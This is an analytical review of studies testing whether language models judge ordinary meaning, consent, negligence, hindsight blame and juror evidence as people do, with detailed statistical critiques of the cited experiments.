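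*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom's approach also assumes there is one correct answer. Cases often reach court because the wording is unclear. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. If the poll split 55 to 45, the judge would learn that the word has no settled meaning in that case, and might turn to the purpose of the contract or another legal principle. A chatbot that reported only the majority's answer would hide this disagreement from the judge.

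Asking the chatbot 100 times would not reliably show how divided people are either. On 25 legal questions about what is reasonable, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' answers were broadly similar to people's but more uniform. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that models may name different winners when asked the same question about a hard case twice, even at a temperature of 0. But this variation comes from a single model, so it doesn't measure disagreement among people.

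## Do models judge consent as people do?

An insurance policy binds the policyholder only if she agreed to it, and a signature or a spoken "yes" doesn't always prove that she did. Most philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists hold that consent is valid only if it is autonomous, so they don't count a "yes" from someone who is acting under a threat, very drunk or unable to understand the decision. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people share this view, and researchers have rerun some of their experiments on language models.

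### Does a thoughtless "yes" count?

Consent could be autonomous because the person was *able* to make a reasoned decision, or because they actually *made* one. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) separates the two with stories about Marvin, whose doctor offers him elective surgery for a painful ankle. In one version, Marvin is an intelligent adult who carefully weighs the pros and cons and says yes. In another, he is just as capable but says yes without thinking at all. In a third, he is incapable of thinking it through and says yes. Other participants read matching stories about sex after a date or a police search of a home, for a total of nine conditions.

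Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the doctor had Marvin's permission, that he would be acting without Marvin's consent, and that Marvin's "yes" didn't count. The researchers reversed the last two ratings and averaged all three. A second study used only the surgery scenario and gave Marvin concrete reasons for deciding badly, such as an impulse, peer pressure or a superstition. In versions where he failed to think the decision through, the text also stated that surgery was the wrong choice for him.

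| How the person said yes | Consent rating, first study | Consent rating, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Able to think it through, and did | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| Able to think it through, but didn't | 6.38 | 5.93 |
| Unable to think it through | 4.78 | 5.21 |

People gave clearly lower ratings only when the capacity was missing, and even those ratings were above the midpoint of 4. In the first study, their agreement that saying yes was the right choice fell from 5.05 to 4.19 when a capable person didn't think, so they did notice the thoughtlessness. But they didn't treat a badly made decision as invalid consent.

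In the first study, participants rated unreflective consent slightly higher. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suspect that participants took the story's emphasis on thoughtlessness as a hint that the consent was invalid, and gave very high ratings to show they disagreed. The difference reversed in the second study and was no longer significant, so it is probably not a stable part of how people think about consent. A model that matches people should rate the first two versions about equally and the third one lower.

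When Almeida and colleagues reran the first study, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all rated unreflective consent significantly below reflective consent. These ratings fit the stricter theory, in which a person must use the capacity as well as have it. The second human study does not rule out a drop of up to about half a point in people's ratings, so how serious the mismatch is depends on how much larger the models' drop was.

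The models differed more clearly from humans in how they judged the consent of people who couldn't think the decision through. In the first study, human participants rated this consent 1.6 points lower than that of people who could have thought it through but didn't. GPT-4's ratings for the two groups differed by only 0.67 points, and neither Llama 2's nor, apparently, Gemini Pro's differed significantly. Llama 2's ratings had little room to differ because they averaged 2.22 on the seven-point scale.

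The result for Gemini Pro is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. Almeida and colleagues say they dropped Claude 2.1 from this analysis, yet they report an overall average of 4.20 for Claude and none for Gemini. Gemini's averages for the three topics have a mean of 4.23, close to the figure given for Claude, so the results labeled Claude are probably Gemini's.

The models also differed from people in how they ranked the topics:

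| Average consent rating | Sex after a date | Surgery | Police search |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.90 | 5.80 | 5.23 |
| GPT-4 | 6.12 | 6.05 | 6.47 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.44 | 4.58 | 4.66 |
| Llama 2 | 2.68 | 2.03 | 1.85 |

People saw the least consent in the police story. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that two officers at the door may put more pressure on someone than a doctor or a date does, or that participants disapproved of the search. But GPT-4 judged consent to be greatest in that story. Almeida and colleagues think it may focus too much on the person's explicit agreement.

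GPT-4's answers correlated most strongly with people's (0.58), followed by Llama 2's (0.39) and Gemini Pro's (0.13), but none of these correlations was statistically significant. Averaging the three questions hides differences between them. People's answers to the three questions rose and fell together reasonably well, with a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. Reliability was 0.63 for GPT-4 and only 0.23 for Llama 2. GPT-4's rises to 0.76 without the first question, which asks about permission, so GPT-4 may have distinguished between permission and consent.

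GPT-4's answers about consent were not unusually uniform, unlike its answers about the chairman. Almeida and colleagues report average standard deviations of 13.11 for GPT-4 and 10.85 for people, which are impossible on a seven-point scale. If these figures are sums over the nine conditions, the averages are about 1.5 and 1.2. The human average would then be close to the one in the original study, and GPT-4's answers would have varied slightly more than people's.

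### A lie about the product or a lie about the deal

Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, found that people often think someone has consented even when a lie led them to say yes, but that their judgment depends on the kind of lie. In one experiment, participants rated how consensual sex was, from 0 to 100, after a man had deceived a woman. The average rating was 79 when he had hidden that he was married and 26 when he had pretended to be his twin brother, whom she was dating.

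Perhaps the second lie undermines consent more because people care more about who their partner is than about whether he is married, or perhaps because the partner's identity is part of what the woman agreed to. Lawyers call a lie *material* if it concerns something that matters to the person's decision, and *essential* if it concerns the nature of what they agree to. The twin's lie is both, so Sommers wrote new stories in which the lie is only one or the other.

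In one scenario, Steve needs to spend a little more at a store to earn a free trip to Europe, so he orders a $50 toy, which he plans to give to charity. In the essential-lie version, the salesperson says the toy is a bicycle, but it is a camera. In the material-lie version, the salesperson falsely says that the purchase will earn reward points. People thought the points mattered more to Steve than the toy, yet they saw more consent when the lie was about the points. Sommers found the same pattern with a medical examination and a tattoo.

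Arbel reran only Steve's story, on eight models of 2025 that answered as 202 invented people:

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Lie about the toy | Lie about the points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it mattered to Steve: people | 5.46 | 6.31 | +0.85 |
| How much it mattered to Steve: models | 5.00 | 6.41 | +1.40 |
| There was consent: people | 3.68 | 4.72 | +1.04 |
| There was consent: models | 2.08 | 2.42 | +0.35 |

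Seven of the eight models rated consent higher after the lie about the points, as people do. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratings hardly changed (−0.10). A model that followed the rule "the more a lie matters, the less consent there is" would have produced the opposite pattern.

Arbel also concludes that the models must have learned how ordinary people think, because legal doctrine would predict the opposite. But the law is less uniform than this suggests. Sommers explains that courts have long distinguished "fraud in the factum", a lie about the act itself, from "fraud in the inducement", a lie about a side issue. Traditionally only the first cancels consent, and her participants' judgments roughly follow this distinction. A model could therefore have learned the pattern from legal texts as easily as from ordinary conversation.

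Testing the pattern on new stories requires a way to decide which lies are essential. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) argues that this method must not rely on ideas about consent. If an experimenter called a lie essential because people thought it cancelled consent, the theory would be true by definition, and a model's agreement with it would mean very little.

### What the same-direction criterion misses

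Arbel calls a model aligned with human judgment if its answers shift in the same direction as people's when the story changes, and the shift is statistically reliable. With m for the models' averages and h for people's, the directions match if:

(m_points − m_toy) and (h_points − h_toy) have the same sign

The differences are +0.35 and +1.04, so the models pass. Arbel uses this criterion because a 6 from a model may not mean the same as a 6 from a person. If a model simply uses the lower part of the scale, comparing raw ratings would exaggerate its disagreement with people.

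A criterion based on the level of the ratings gives a very different result. The models' consent ratings are 1.60 points lower than people's after the lie about the toy and 2.30 points lower after the lie about the points, for a mean absolute error of 1.95 points. The second error is large enough to change the verdict, because people's average of 4.72 is on the side of the scale that means Steve consented, and the models' average of 2.42 is well on the other side. A lawyer who used these models to find out whether ordinary people think Steve consented would get the wrong answer, even though the models had passed the test.

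Adding 1.95 points to the models' average rating for each lie would leave an error of 0.35 in each, but we can calculate this correction only because people have already judged the same story. The correction would also leave the gap between the models' ratings of the two lies at about a third of the gap between people's ratings.

The criterion is more useful for narrower questions, such as which of two misleading sales pitches people would find worse. A regulator asking that may need only the direction of the shift. Even then, requiring the shift to be reliable offers limited protection, because with enough simulated sessions a tiny shift becomes statistically reliable.

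Arbel also measured how far each model's shifts in consent and importance were from the human ones. With personas, Grok-4-Fast came closest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was furthest, mainly because it exaggerated the increase in importance. Without personas, GPT-5 Chat came closest. This test is stricter than comparing only the direction of the shifts because it also considers their size. But it ignores the level of the judgments, so a model could match both shifts perfectly while denying consent in cases where most people see it.

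### Are eight models eight pieces of evidence?

Arbel reports a p-value of 0.035 for the result that seven of eight models moved in the human direction. This is the probability of getting at least seven heads in eight tosses of a fair coin:

(8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 9 / 256 = 0.035

The p-value covers only results in the predicted direction. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction would double it to 0.07. A one-sided test is defensible here because the prediction came from the human experiment.

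The bigger problem is that coin tosses are independent, while models that share training text are not. If that text contains a certain view of lies and consent, several models can pick it up, and their agreement is then partly one fact counted several times. When the results of any two models have a correlation of ρ, k models carry roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

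We don't know ρ for these models. If it were 0.3, eight models would be worth about 2.6 independent ones. Even three independent models would all move in the right direction by chance one time in eight, a p-value of 0.125. The result could still be real, but 0.035 makes it look more certain than it is. Arbel also combined the models in a meta-analysis that allows them to differ and found an average shift of about 0.4 points. This is better than counting directions, but such an analysis normally assumes that the models are independent too.

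A study of medical ethics shows that models can have a lot in common. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu (2025) gave 44 invented cases about patient autonomy to five physicians and three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Twelve concerned informed consent or the capacity to give it, and others covered topics such as refusing treatment and confidentiality. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses help, and the question is whether the ambulance crew should take him to hospital anyway.

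Mugu compared the models with the physicians' majority answer using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa agreement with the physicians was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 0.14 for Llama and 0 for Gemini, which matched them on exactly half of the cases. But the models agreed with one another at 0.73, almost as closely as the physicians agreed among themselves (0.77). The three models came from different companies, yet most of their disagreements with the physicians were on the same cases. Agreement among three such models on a new case would therefore be weak evidence of what the physicians would think.

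Mugu then revised the prompts until the number of disagreements stopped falling. Kappa rose to between 0.73 and 0.82, but this was measured on the same 44 cases used to revise the prompts. Some revised prompts also hinted at the answer. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Mugu first asked whether the surgeon could proceed, and Gemini answered yes. Mugu then asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no, because a parent or guardian had to agree. This removed the need to identify consent as the issue, which may be the hardest part if a hospital wants to use a model to detect missing consent.

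### A hidden fee

Arbel's third experiment does compare the levels of models' and people's ratings, because a regulator who uses a model to predict public opinion needs to know what people think as well as which way their views shift. It reruns a survey by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers about a consumer named Will. A company tells Will, in person and on a flyer, that there is no fee. The contract's fine print allows one, and he later finds that the company charges $2.99 for each payment it processes. Participants rated how far Will had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it.

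Laypeople saw more consent than legally trained people did and thought a court was more likely to enforce the fee. They seem to give great weight to a signed contract, even when the company got the signature by deception. With answers from both groups, Arbel could test which one the models resemble.

All eight models gave the highest rating to enforcement and the lowest to fairness, with consent in between. Laypeople and lawyers both rank the three in this order, so the order can't show which group a model resembles. Arbel therefore treated each model's three average ratings as a point in three-dimensional space and measured its distance from the corresponding points for laypeople and lawyers. Five models were closer to laypeople, which is about what chance would produce, as calculated earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to lawyers.

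The separate questions are more informative than the overall distance. The models' average on enforcement did not differ significantly from laypeople's, but they rated the fee as significantly less fair. On consent, they fell about midway between the two groups. A regulator could therefore get a good estimate from the models of whether the public expects to have to pay, but not of how angry people would be about paying.

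Personas moved the models about 0.3 points closer to laypeople on each question, and six of the eight models were closer overall. Arbel notes that 23 of the 24 averages (three for each model) were within one standard deviation of the lay average. This is a lenient test, since roughly two-thirds of individual people would usually pass it. An average over many simulated people should be much closer to the lay average than one person's answer is.

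It is also unclear who the lawyers were. Arbel's main text calls them legal professionals from Harvard and Yale Law Schools, but a footnote refers to 92 clerks in California courts. The two groups may see hidden fees differently, so the "closer to lawyers" result is hard to interpret.

### Why did the models see so little consent in Steve's story?

Arbel suggests that the low ratings may come from safety training. A model trained to be careful about consent might hesitate to say that anyone consented after a lie. He calls this speculative and says that his experiment can't identify the cause. Personas reduced the share of the models' ratings of how much the points mattered that were at the top of the scale from about 73% to 42%, but they did not bring the consent ratings up to the human level. The two distortions therefore probably have different causes, which fits Arbel's suggestion.

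Gemini Pro's 2023 ratings also fit the safety-training explanation, since they were lowest for sex, the topic on which developers have most reason to train for caution. But GPT-4 had gone through similar training, and it rated consent higher than people did in all three kinds of story. The 2025 models' consent ratings were also not especially low in the hidden-fee story, although that story involves deception too. If safety training is responsible, its effect depends heavily on the model and the story.

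Alternatively, the models may have learned a general principle from academic writing. Sommers says the standard scholarly view is that deception invalidates consent, and the standard view of autonomy is stricter than most people's. A model that had learned both views would give low ratings to Steve's consent, whichever lie he heard, and would rate a thoughtless "yes" below a thoughtful one, as the models did. This is also a conjecture, and it explains GPT-4's high ratings no better than safety training does.

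Experimenters could test the first explanation by giving the same stories to a model before and after its safety training, as Raimondi and colleagues did with side effects and fine-tuning. If the training is responsible, the ratings should be lower after it. Stories from Sommers's other experiments could test the second explanation. In one experiment, a man gets a woman to sleep with him either by lying about being married or by threatening to reveal her secret. People found the lie and the threat about equally wrong, but rated her consent 44 points higher, out of 100, after the lie. A model that had learned that deception invalidates consent should show a much smaller gap. Because a sexual story might itself make the model cautious, experimenters should also use Sommers's story about a homeowner who lies to buyers about termites.

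## Do models judge negligence and blame as people do?

In law, people are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would. Suppose a shopkeeper doesn't salt the icy pavement outside her door, and a customer slips. We could ask whether most shopkeepers salt their pavements, or whether salt would have cost less than the accidents it prevents. American textbooks emphasise the second question. Under a well-known formula from the judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

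B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss the accident would cause. Courts treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the matter.

### Common practice and cost

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tested which of the two matters more to ordinary people. He gave 99 participants four accident stories in which either 90% or 10% of people took a precaution, and the precaution was either cheap enough to be worth taking or too expensive. Participants said whether the person was negligent and how confident they were, and Jaeger combined the two answers into a 21-point score. Arbel reran the experiment on seven models:

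| Rise in the negligence score | People (95% interval) | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution common, not rare | 4.98 (3.39 to 6.58) | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| Precaution cheap, not expensive | 1.11 (−0.35 to 2.56) | 4.41 | 6.75 |
| Ratio of the two effects | 4.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

Like people, the models gave more weight to common practice than to cost, but they reacted more strongly than people did to both. Without personas, they gave cost nearly as much weight as common practice. Personas brought the models closer to people on cost but moved them slightly further away on common practice, to which they had already overreacted.

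The human ratio is uncertain because the effect of cost was not statistically significant. If the true effect of cost were at the top of its interval, the ratio would be about 2 to 1, close to the ratio for models with personas. The sizes of the effects are better evidence of a mismatch, because the models' averages are above the human interval for both effects.

Arbel offers two explanations for the models' sensitivity to cost. The models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or people may care about cost a little and Jaeger's study was too small to show it. Arbel suggests a larger human study, which is a good idea because a study would need roughly 340 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.11 points. But a small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 4.41 is well above the highest value that fits Jaeger's data.

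The scoring may also exaggerate the models' reactions. Suppose the scale runs from −10 for a fully confident "not negligent" to +10 for a fully confident "negligent", and the share of "negligent" verdicts rises from 40% to 70%. The average score rises by 3 points if everyone's confidence is 5, and by 6 points if it is 10. A model that reached the same verdicts as people with twice the confidence would show both effects at twice the size. This could explain why common practice affected the models' scores about twice as much as people's, but not why cost affected them four times as much.

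The averages also hide differences between models. With personas, Mistral Medium came closest to people overall, with effects of 7.42 for common practice and 1.69 for cost, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an effect of 6.23 for common practice, which was inside the human interval, but it was the only model that gave cost more weight than common practice. A researcher who had varied only common practice would have judged Gemini a better match than Mistral.

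Arbel concludes that the models learned how people talk about reasonable care, because models following legal theory would have put cost first. The evidence for this is mixed. Cost had a large effect without personas, as we would expect if legal texts had also shaped the answers. The order of the factors also depends on the stories, since 90% against 10% is a stark contrast and a starker difference in cost might have mattered more. This makes the order weaker evidence about where the models' judgments come from, though the comparison between people and models is still fair because both judged the same stories.

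### Judging after the accident

Negligence depends on what someone could have known beforehand, but people usually judge it after something has gone wrong. Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants for *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* and found that a harmful outcome makes the harm seem more probable in retrospect. People then see the person who caused it as more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) had reported a similar chain from probability to negligence to moral judgment.

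Nobes and colleagues (2023) report that outcomes affect blame mainly through perceived negligence, but can also affect punishment directly. People tend to punish an accident heavily only if the person who caused it was negligent and the outcome was bad. Psychologists disagree about whether it is a bias to let outcomes affect these judgments, since an accident is some evidence that the act was dangerous. Whether models should judge the same way is a separate question.

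Almeida and colleagues reran two of these experiments on their four models from 2023. In the first, each participant estimated the probability of harm, learned whether it had occurred, and then made six judgments. People's first estimates did not differ significantly between those who went on to learn of harm and those who did not. Afterward, people who had learned of harm gave higher ratings than the others for the probability of harm, negligence, blame, punishment, and how little reason the character had to expect a safe outcome. Only the recklessness ratings did not differ significantly. The largest effect was d = 0.83.

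GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave significantly higher ratings on all six judgments, including recklessness, with effect sizes between 1.43 and 5.97. Gemini Pro gave significantly higher ratings only on the two judgments about probability (d = 3.00 and 2.70), but it produced just 28 usable responses.

Some of this gap comes from the models' more uniform answers, since a smaller spread inflates d. The standard deviation within a condition averaged 1.62 for people and 0.88 for models. If the models had shown the same difference in ratings as people, their smaller spread would have raised the largest human effect to about

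0.83 × 1.62 / 0.88 ≈ 1.5

Most of the models' effects were larger, so their ratings must also have moved further than people's. This calculation is rough because 0.88 is an average over all the models. A model with a spread of only 0.23 could have reached an effect of 5.97 without its ratings moving any further than people's. But Almeida and colleagues also compared the ratings without dividing by each model's own spread, and the effect of the outcome still differed significantly between respondents on all six judgments.

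Llama 2's results call for particular caution. Its first estimates differed between the two groups (d = 0.60) before either group was told the outcome. This difference could be due to chance or to missing answers, since only 54 of Llama 2's 100 runs were usable, and whether a run was usable depended partly on how the model replied after being told the outcome.

In the chairman experiment, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 exaggerated praise as well as blame. They gave the chairman more blame than people did for harming the environment, and more praise for helping it.

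### When both outcomes are visible

In the second experiment, participants saw the harmless and the harmful version together and made no estimate beforehand. People then recognised that the two characters had taken much the same risk, or at least rated them as if they had. The models no longer resembled one another:

| | Probability, recklessness and negligence | Blame and punishment |
|---|---|---|
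| People | Small differences between outcomes | Larger differences |
| GPT-4 | No significant differences | Large differences |
| Gemini Pro (27 usable runs) | No significant differences | No significant differences |
| Claude 2.1 | Large differences, except in the probability of harm | Larger than when it saw one outcome |
| Llama 2 | Mostly larger than when it saw one outcome | Larger than when it saw one outcome |

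GPT-4 was closest to the human pattern, though it gave the probability of harm as 50% for both outcomes in all 99 usable runs. Claude 2.1 partly matched the pattern. Showing it both outcomes reduced the effect of outcome on its negligence judgments from 5.77 to 1.73, but increased the effect on its blame judgments from 4.47 to 6.37. Showing Llama 2 both outcomes didn't make its judgments any more even-handed.

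The correlations don't reveal these disagreements. All four models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.82 or more in this experiment, higher than in most of the other experiments. But some questions used a scale from 0 to 100 and others a scale from 1 to 7. Almeida and colleagues evidently combined the two without converting them, because the average spreads they report here, 9.99 for people and 7.19 for models, are impossible on the 1 to 7 scale. If they calculated the correlations from the same ratings, they mixed averages around 50 with averages around 4. The ratings of anyone who used both scales sensibly would then correlate strongly with people's, whatever that person thought about outcomes.

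### Simulated jurors

Harrington and Stillwell tested judgments about evidence rather than care. About 1,200 people imagined serving on the jury at George and William's joint trial for robbery. George had confessed to the police, and participants were told to believe him. Each participant read one of four versions of the confession and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find *William* guilty. George either named William, said he did it with "the other person", said he did it with someone whose name was replaced by a blank, or described a conversation that implicated William only when combined with William's own testimony. The wordings come from US Supreme Court cases about when a confession implicates a co-defendant so directly that jurors could not ignore it.

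GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then rated the same evidence while simulating jurors with the participants' demographic profiles. On average, Claude's ratings were 2.34 points lower than the participants', Gemini's were 0.81 higher, and GPT-4.1's were 0.04 lower.

Most of Claude's error came from two of the wordings. Combining the averages that Harrington and Stillwell report for each level of education gives:

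| George's confession | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "The other person", or a blank | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Names William, or implicates him indirectly | 5.9 | 5.4 |

People could see that William was the only other defendant, and presumably inferred that he was the accomplice. Claude often objected that George hadn't named William. They disagreed about what the evidence implies, so we learn little about whether Claude judges responsibility as people do.

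GPT-4.1's average offset may also hide errors that cancel out. When George named William, the model gave a rating of 9 for every simulated juror in several groups, including the 46 Black jurors and the 33 whose education ended with a high school diploma. Harrington and Stillwell conclude that the model treated identity as a rule that determined the answer. A simpler explanation is that it gave almost everyone a 9. The 46 Black jurors presumably varied in income, education and politics, and those differences didn't change the rating.

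The claim that models exaggerate differences between groups is also doubtful, because some of the reported figures contradict each other. In one passage, Gemini's simulated Republicans rate the evidence 1.59 points higher than its Democrats, but in another they rate it 0.17 points lower. The table of errors by party supports the second figure. The article gives Gemini's average for Black jurors as 5.51, but adding the reported error of +0.82 to the human average of 6.25 gives 7.07. Claude's ratings were too low by similar amounts for most groups, including white jurors (−2.36) and Black jurors (−2.44). The clearest failures are therefore Claude's response to the vaguer confessions and the lack of variation between simulated jurors.

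### Do the jurors contradict Arbel?

Harrington and Stillwell's test is generally harder than Arbel's. Arbel tests whether a group's average rating moves in the right direction when the story changes. Harrington and Stillwell test whether a model can predict one person's rating from five demographic facts, which may be only weakly related to how that person weighs a confession. A model that predicted the correct average rating for whichever wording each juror read would pass Arbel's test but still miss individual ratings by about two points.

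But Claude Sonnet 4 would probably have failed Arbel's test as well. People's average was 0.4 points lower for the other two confessions than for the two vaguer ones, while Claude's was 3.5 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because the other two include both the most direct confession and an indirect one. Still, it suggests that a model's judgments of evidence can shift in the opposite direction from people's, even if models generally get the direction right on negligence.

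Harrington and Stillwell propose solving the problem by training models on human answers. They trained Mistral-7B, a small openly available model, on their participants' responses, pairing each question with the average or most common answer. They report that its answers to several questions became statistically consistent with people's. They have not yet carried out their plan to collect more than 5,000 responses and set some aside for testing.

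Setting aside some participants for testing won't be enough, however. With only four confessions, a model can do well by memorising four averages, because new participants who read the same confessions would give roughly the same averages. To see whether the model has learned how jurors weigh evidence, the researchers would need to test it on a confession it has never seen.

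## Does a match in one domain carry over to another?

A model that predicted how jurors weigh a confession it had never seen would still have shown only that it can judge confessions. Researchers often want to infer more. If a model matches people on broken rules, perhaps it also matches them on consent, and a few narrow tests could support a claim about moral or legal judgment in general. Almeida and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this, because they put the same models through a series of experiments and, for seven of them, calculated the correlation between each model's averages and people's:

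| Experiment (number of averages compared) | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (9) | 0.96 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown (12) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Rule violation (31) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Hindsight, separate groups (12) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Moral values questionnaire (15) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Causation (16) | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
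| Consent (9) | 0.58 | – | 0.13 | 0.39 |

The questionnaire asks how much considerations such as suffering, loyalty and purity matter in deciding whether something is right or wrong. (The paper's main table gives Llama 2's correlation there as 0.60, but that is its correlation with Gemini Pro. The text and the supplementary results support 0.86.)

Some patterns carry over. GPT-4 has the highest correlation in every experiment except the questionnaire, and causation and consent have the lowest correlations for every model that has a result. But even GPT-4's correlations range from 0.58 to 0.96.

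### Are the differences larger than chance?

With so few averages behind each correlation, some of this variation must be noise. To compare two correlations, we convert each to Fisher's z, the quantity used earlier for confidence intervals, and divide the difference by its standard error. With K₁ and K₂ as the numbers of conditions:

(z₁ − z₂) / √[1 / (K₁ − 3) + 1 / (K₂ − 3)]

If the true correlations were equal, the result would lie beyond 2 in either direction only about one time in 20. For GPT-4, it is:

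| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (0.92) and consent (0.58) | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| Rules (0.92) and causation (0.68) | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Causation (0.68) and consent (0.58) | 0.3 | 0.73 |

Although causation is closer to rules than consent is, its result is slightly stronger because the causation experiment had 16 conditions and the consent experiment had nine.

Choosing pairs after seeing the correlations makes a large difference easier to find. Seven experiments make 21 pairs, and about one of them should pass the usual threshold by chance even if GPT-4 matched people equally well everywhere. In fact, six do. A test of all seven correlations at once avoids having to choose pairs:

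Q = Σ (Kᵢ − 3)(zᵢ − z̄)²

Here z̄ is the average of the seven values, weighted by Kᵢ − 3. Q is 13.9, and a value that high would occur about 3% of the time if the true correlations were equal. GPT-4 therefore probably matched people better in some experiments than in others, though the evidence is modest. We can't tell from these data whether it matched them better on causation or on consent.

Stronger evidence comes from a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which used the same format for two kinds of judgment. All six models matched the majority more often on intention than on causation, and GPT-4o's gap was 30 percentage points, or about 4.5 standard errors. But people may agree with each other more about intention, which would make the majority easier to predict.

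### What else changes a correlation

A real difference between two correlations can come from the stories or the human data rather than the model. The spread of the human averages has the most influence.

In the deception experiment, for example, the stories came in versions written to make the deception seem forbidden (0), permissible (1) or obligatory (2). People's average ratings fell into three groups, at 0.33–0.39, 1.03–1.13 and 1.47–1.79. A program that recognised the three versions and always answered 0, 1 or 2 would correlate with people at 0.99, which is higher than GPT-4's 0.96. Differences within each group have little effect on the correlation, so GPT-4 scored 0.96 even though, among the three obligatory cases, it gave its highest average to the one that people gave their lowest.

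The consent experiment had no such wide gaps. People's averages for reflective, unreflective and incapable consent all lay within 1.6 points of one another on a scale from 1 to 7. If s is the standard deviation of the human averages and e is the standard deviation of the model's errors, and the errors are unrelated to the averages, then:

r = s / √(s² + e²)

If a model's errors are 0.5 points, its correlation with the human averages is 0.95 when those averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 and 0.71 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

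Noise in the human averages lowers the highest correlation a model can reach, called the noise ceiling. The model's averages are noisy too, and GPT-4's causation averages came from about half as many runs per condition as its averages on rules. The human participants also differed between experiments, so comparing rules with consent partly means comparing Irish law students with a different group.

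*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that models agree better with people on scenarios that people don't find confusing. If the consent stories were harder to follow than the stories about rules, that could also explain a lower correlation.

These details can matter a lot. Gemini Pro's correlations in the two hindsight experiments were 0.44 and 0.95, even though both experiments used the same story material and the same six questions. They differ by 2.9 standard errors, more than any two of GPT-4's correlations do. This is probably because the second calculation mixed scales of different lengths. The first correlation is also unreliable because there were few usable runs.

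Almeida and colleagues tested most domains with a single experiment, so we can't tell whether a result reflects the domain or that particular experiment. To attribute a difference between consent and rules to the domain, we would need several experiments on each, and the results would have to differ more between the two domains than within them.

### The best-matched model changes too

Arbel's experiments on models from 2025 have the same limitation, but they show that the closest match to people in one domain may not be the closest in another. Mistral Medium was the closest on negligence, but on consent it was behind Grok-4-Fast and Kimi K2. Combining the errors in the two shifts Arbel measured on consent, Mistral was 1.05 points away from people, compared with 0.65 for Grok and 0.91 for Kimi. (Arbel's summary names Kimi K2 as the best on consent, but Grok's distance is smaller.) In the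 hidden-fee survey, Mistral's ratings were nearer to lawyers' than to laypeople's.

A law firm that chose Mistral for its negligence results would therefore not have the best available model for questions about consent, and might get a lawyer's view of a contract when it wanted a consumer's. But we can't attribute the change in ranking to the domain alone, because removing the personas was enough to put GPT-5 Chat first on consent, and the consent experiment used only the story about Steve's toy.

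### The 0.95 correlation

The best-known claim about moral judgment in general rests on a single correlation, reported in 2023 by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They compared the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 with people on 464 scenarios from five published papers. They gave the model 16 further scenarios as examples, then had it rate the 464 on a scale from −4 to 4. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95.

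*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the scenarios as ranging from mild acts to severe ones, such as harming another person. They included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car.

An invented example shows what such a range can do. Suppose half of the scenarios are good acts, which people rate 2.5 on average, and half are bad acts, which they rate −2.5. Within each half, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. A program that can only tell good from bad, and so answers 2.5 or −2.5 every time, will correlate with people at

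2.5 / √(2.5² + 0.8²) = 0.95

The program can't distinguish stealing a parking space from murder. Dillion and colleagues' model may well have done better, but the overall correlation doesn't show that it did. A separate correlation for the bad acts would be more informative, but the article doesn't give one. It gives correlations for men and women and for different age groups, all above 0.93. A model could reach such figures without capturing anything on which the groups disagree, because almost everyone agrees that saving a life is better than stealing a parking space.

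A model can also have a high overall correlation and fail completely on one kind of case. Suppose the human averages have a standard deviation of 2, and a model matches them exactly on 454 scenarios but is off by four points, half the length of the scale, on the other ten. If some of those errors are too high and others too low, the correlation is still about 0.96. If those ten were the only scenarios about consent, the model could be useless for judging consent and still closely match human judgments overall.

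Dillion and colleagues call their result "just one anecdote", though others have drawn a broad claim from it. They suggest that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on obvious features such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim. They expect less agreement where considerations compete, and they found examples. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't. The model also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

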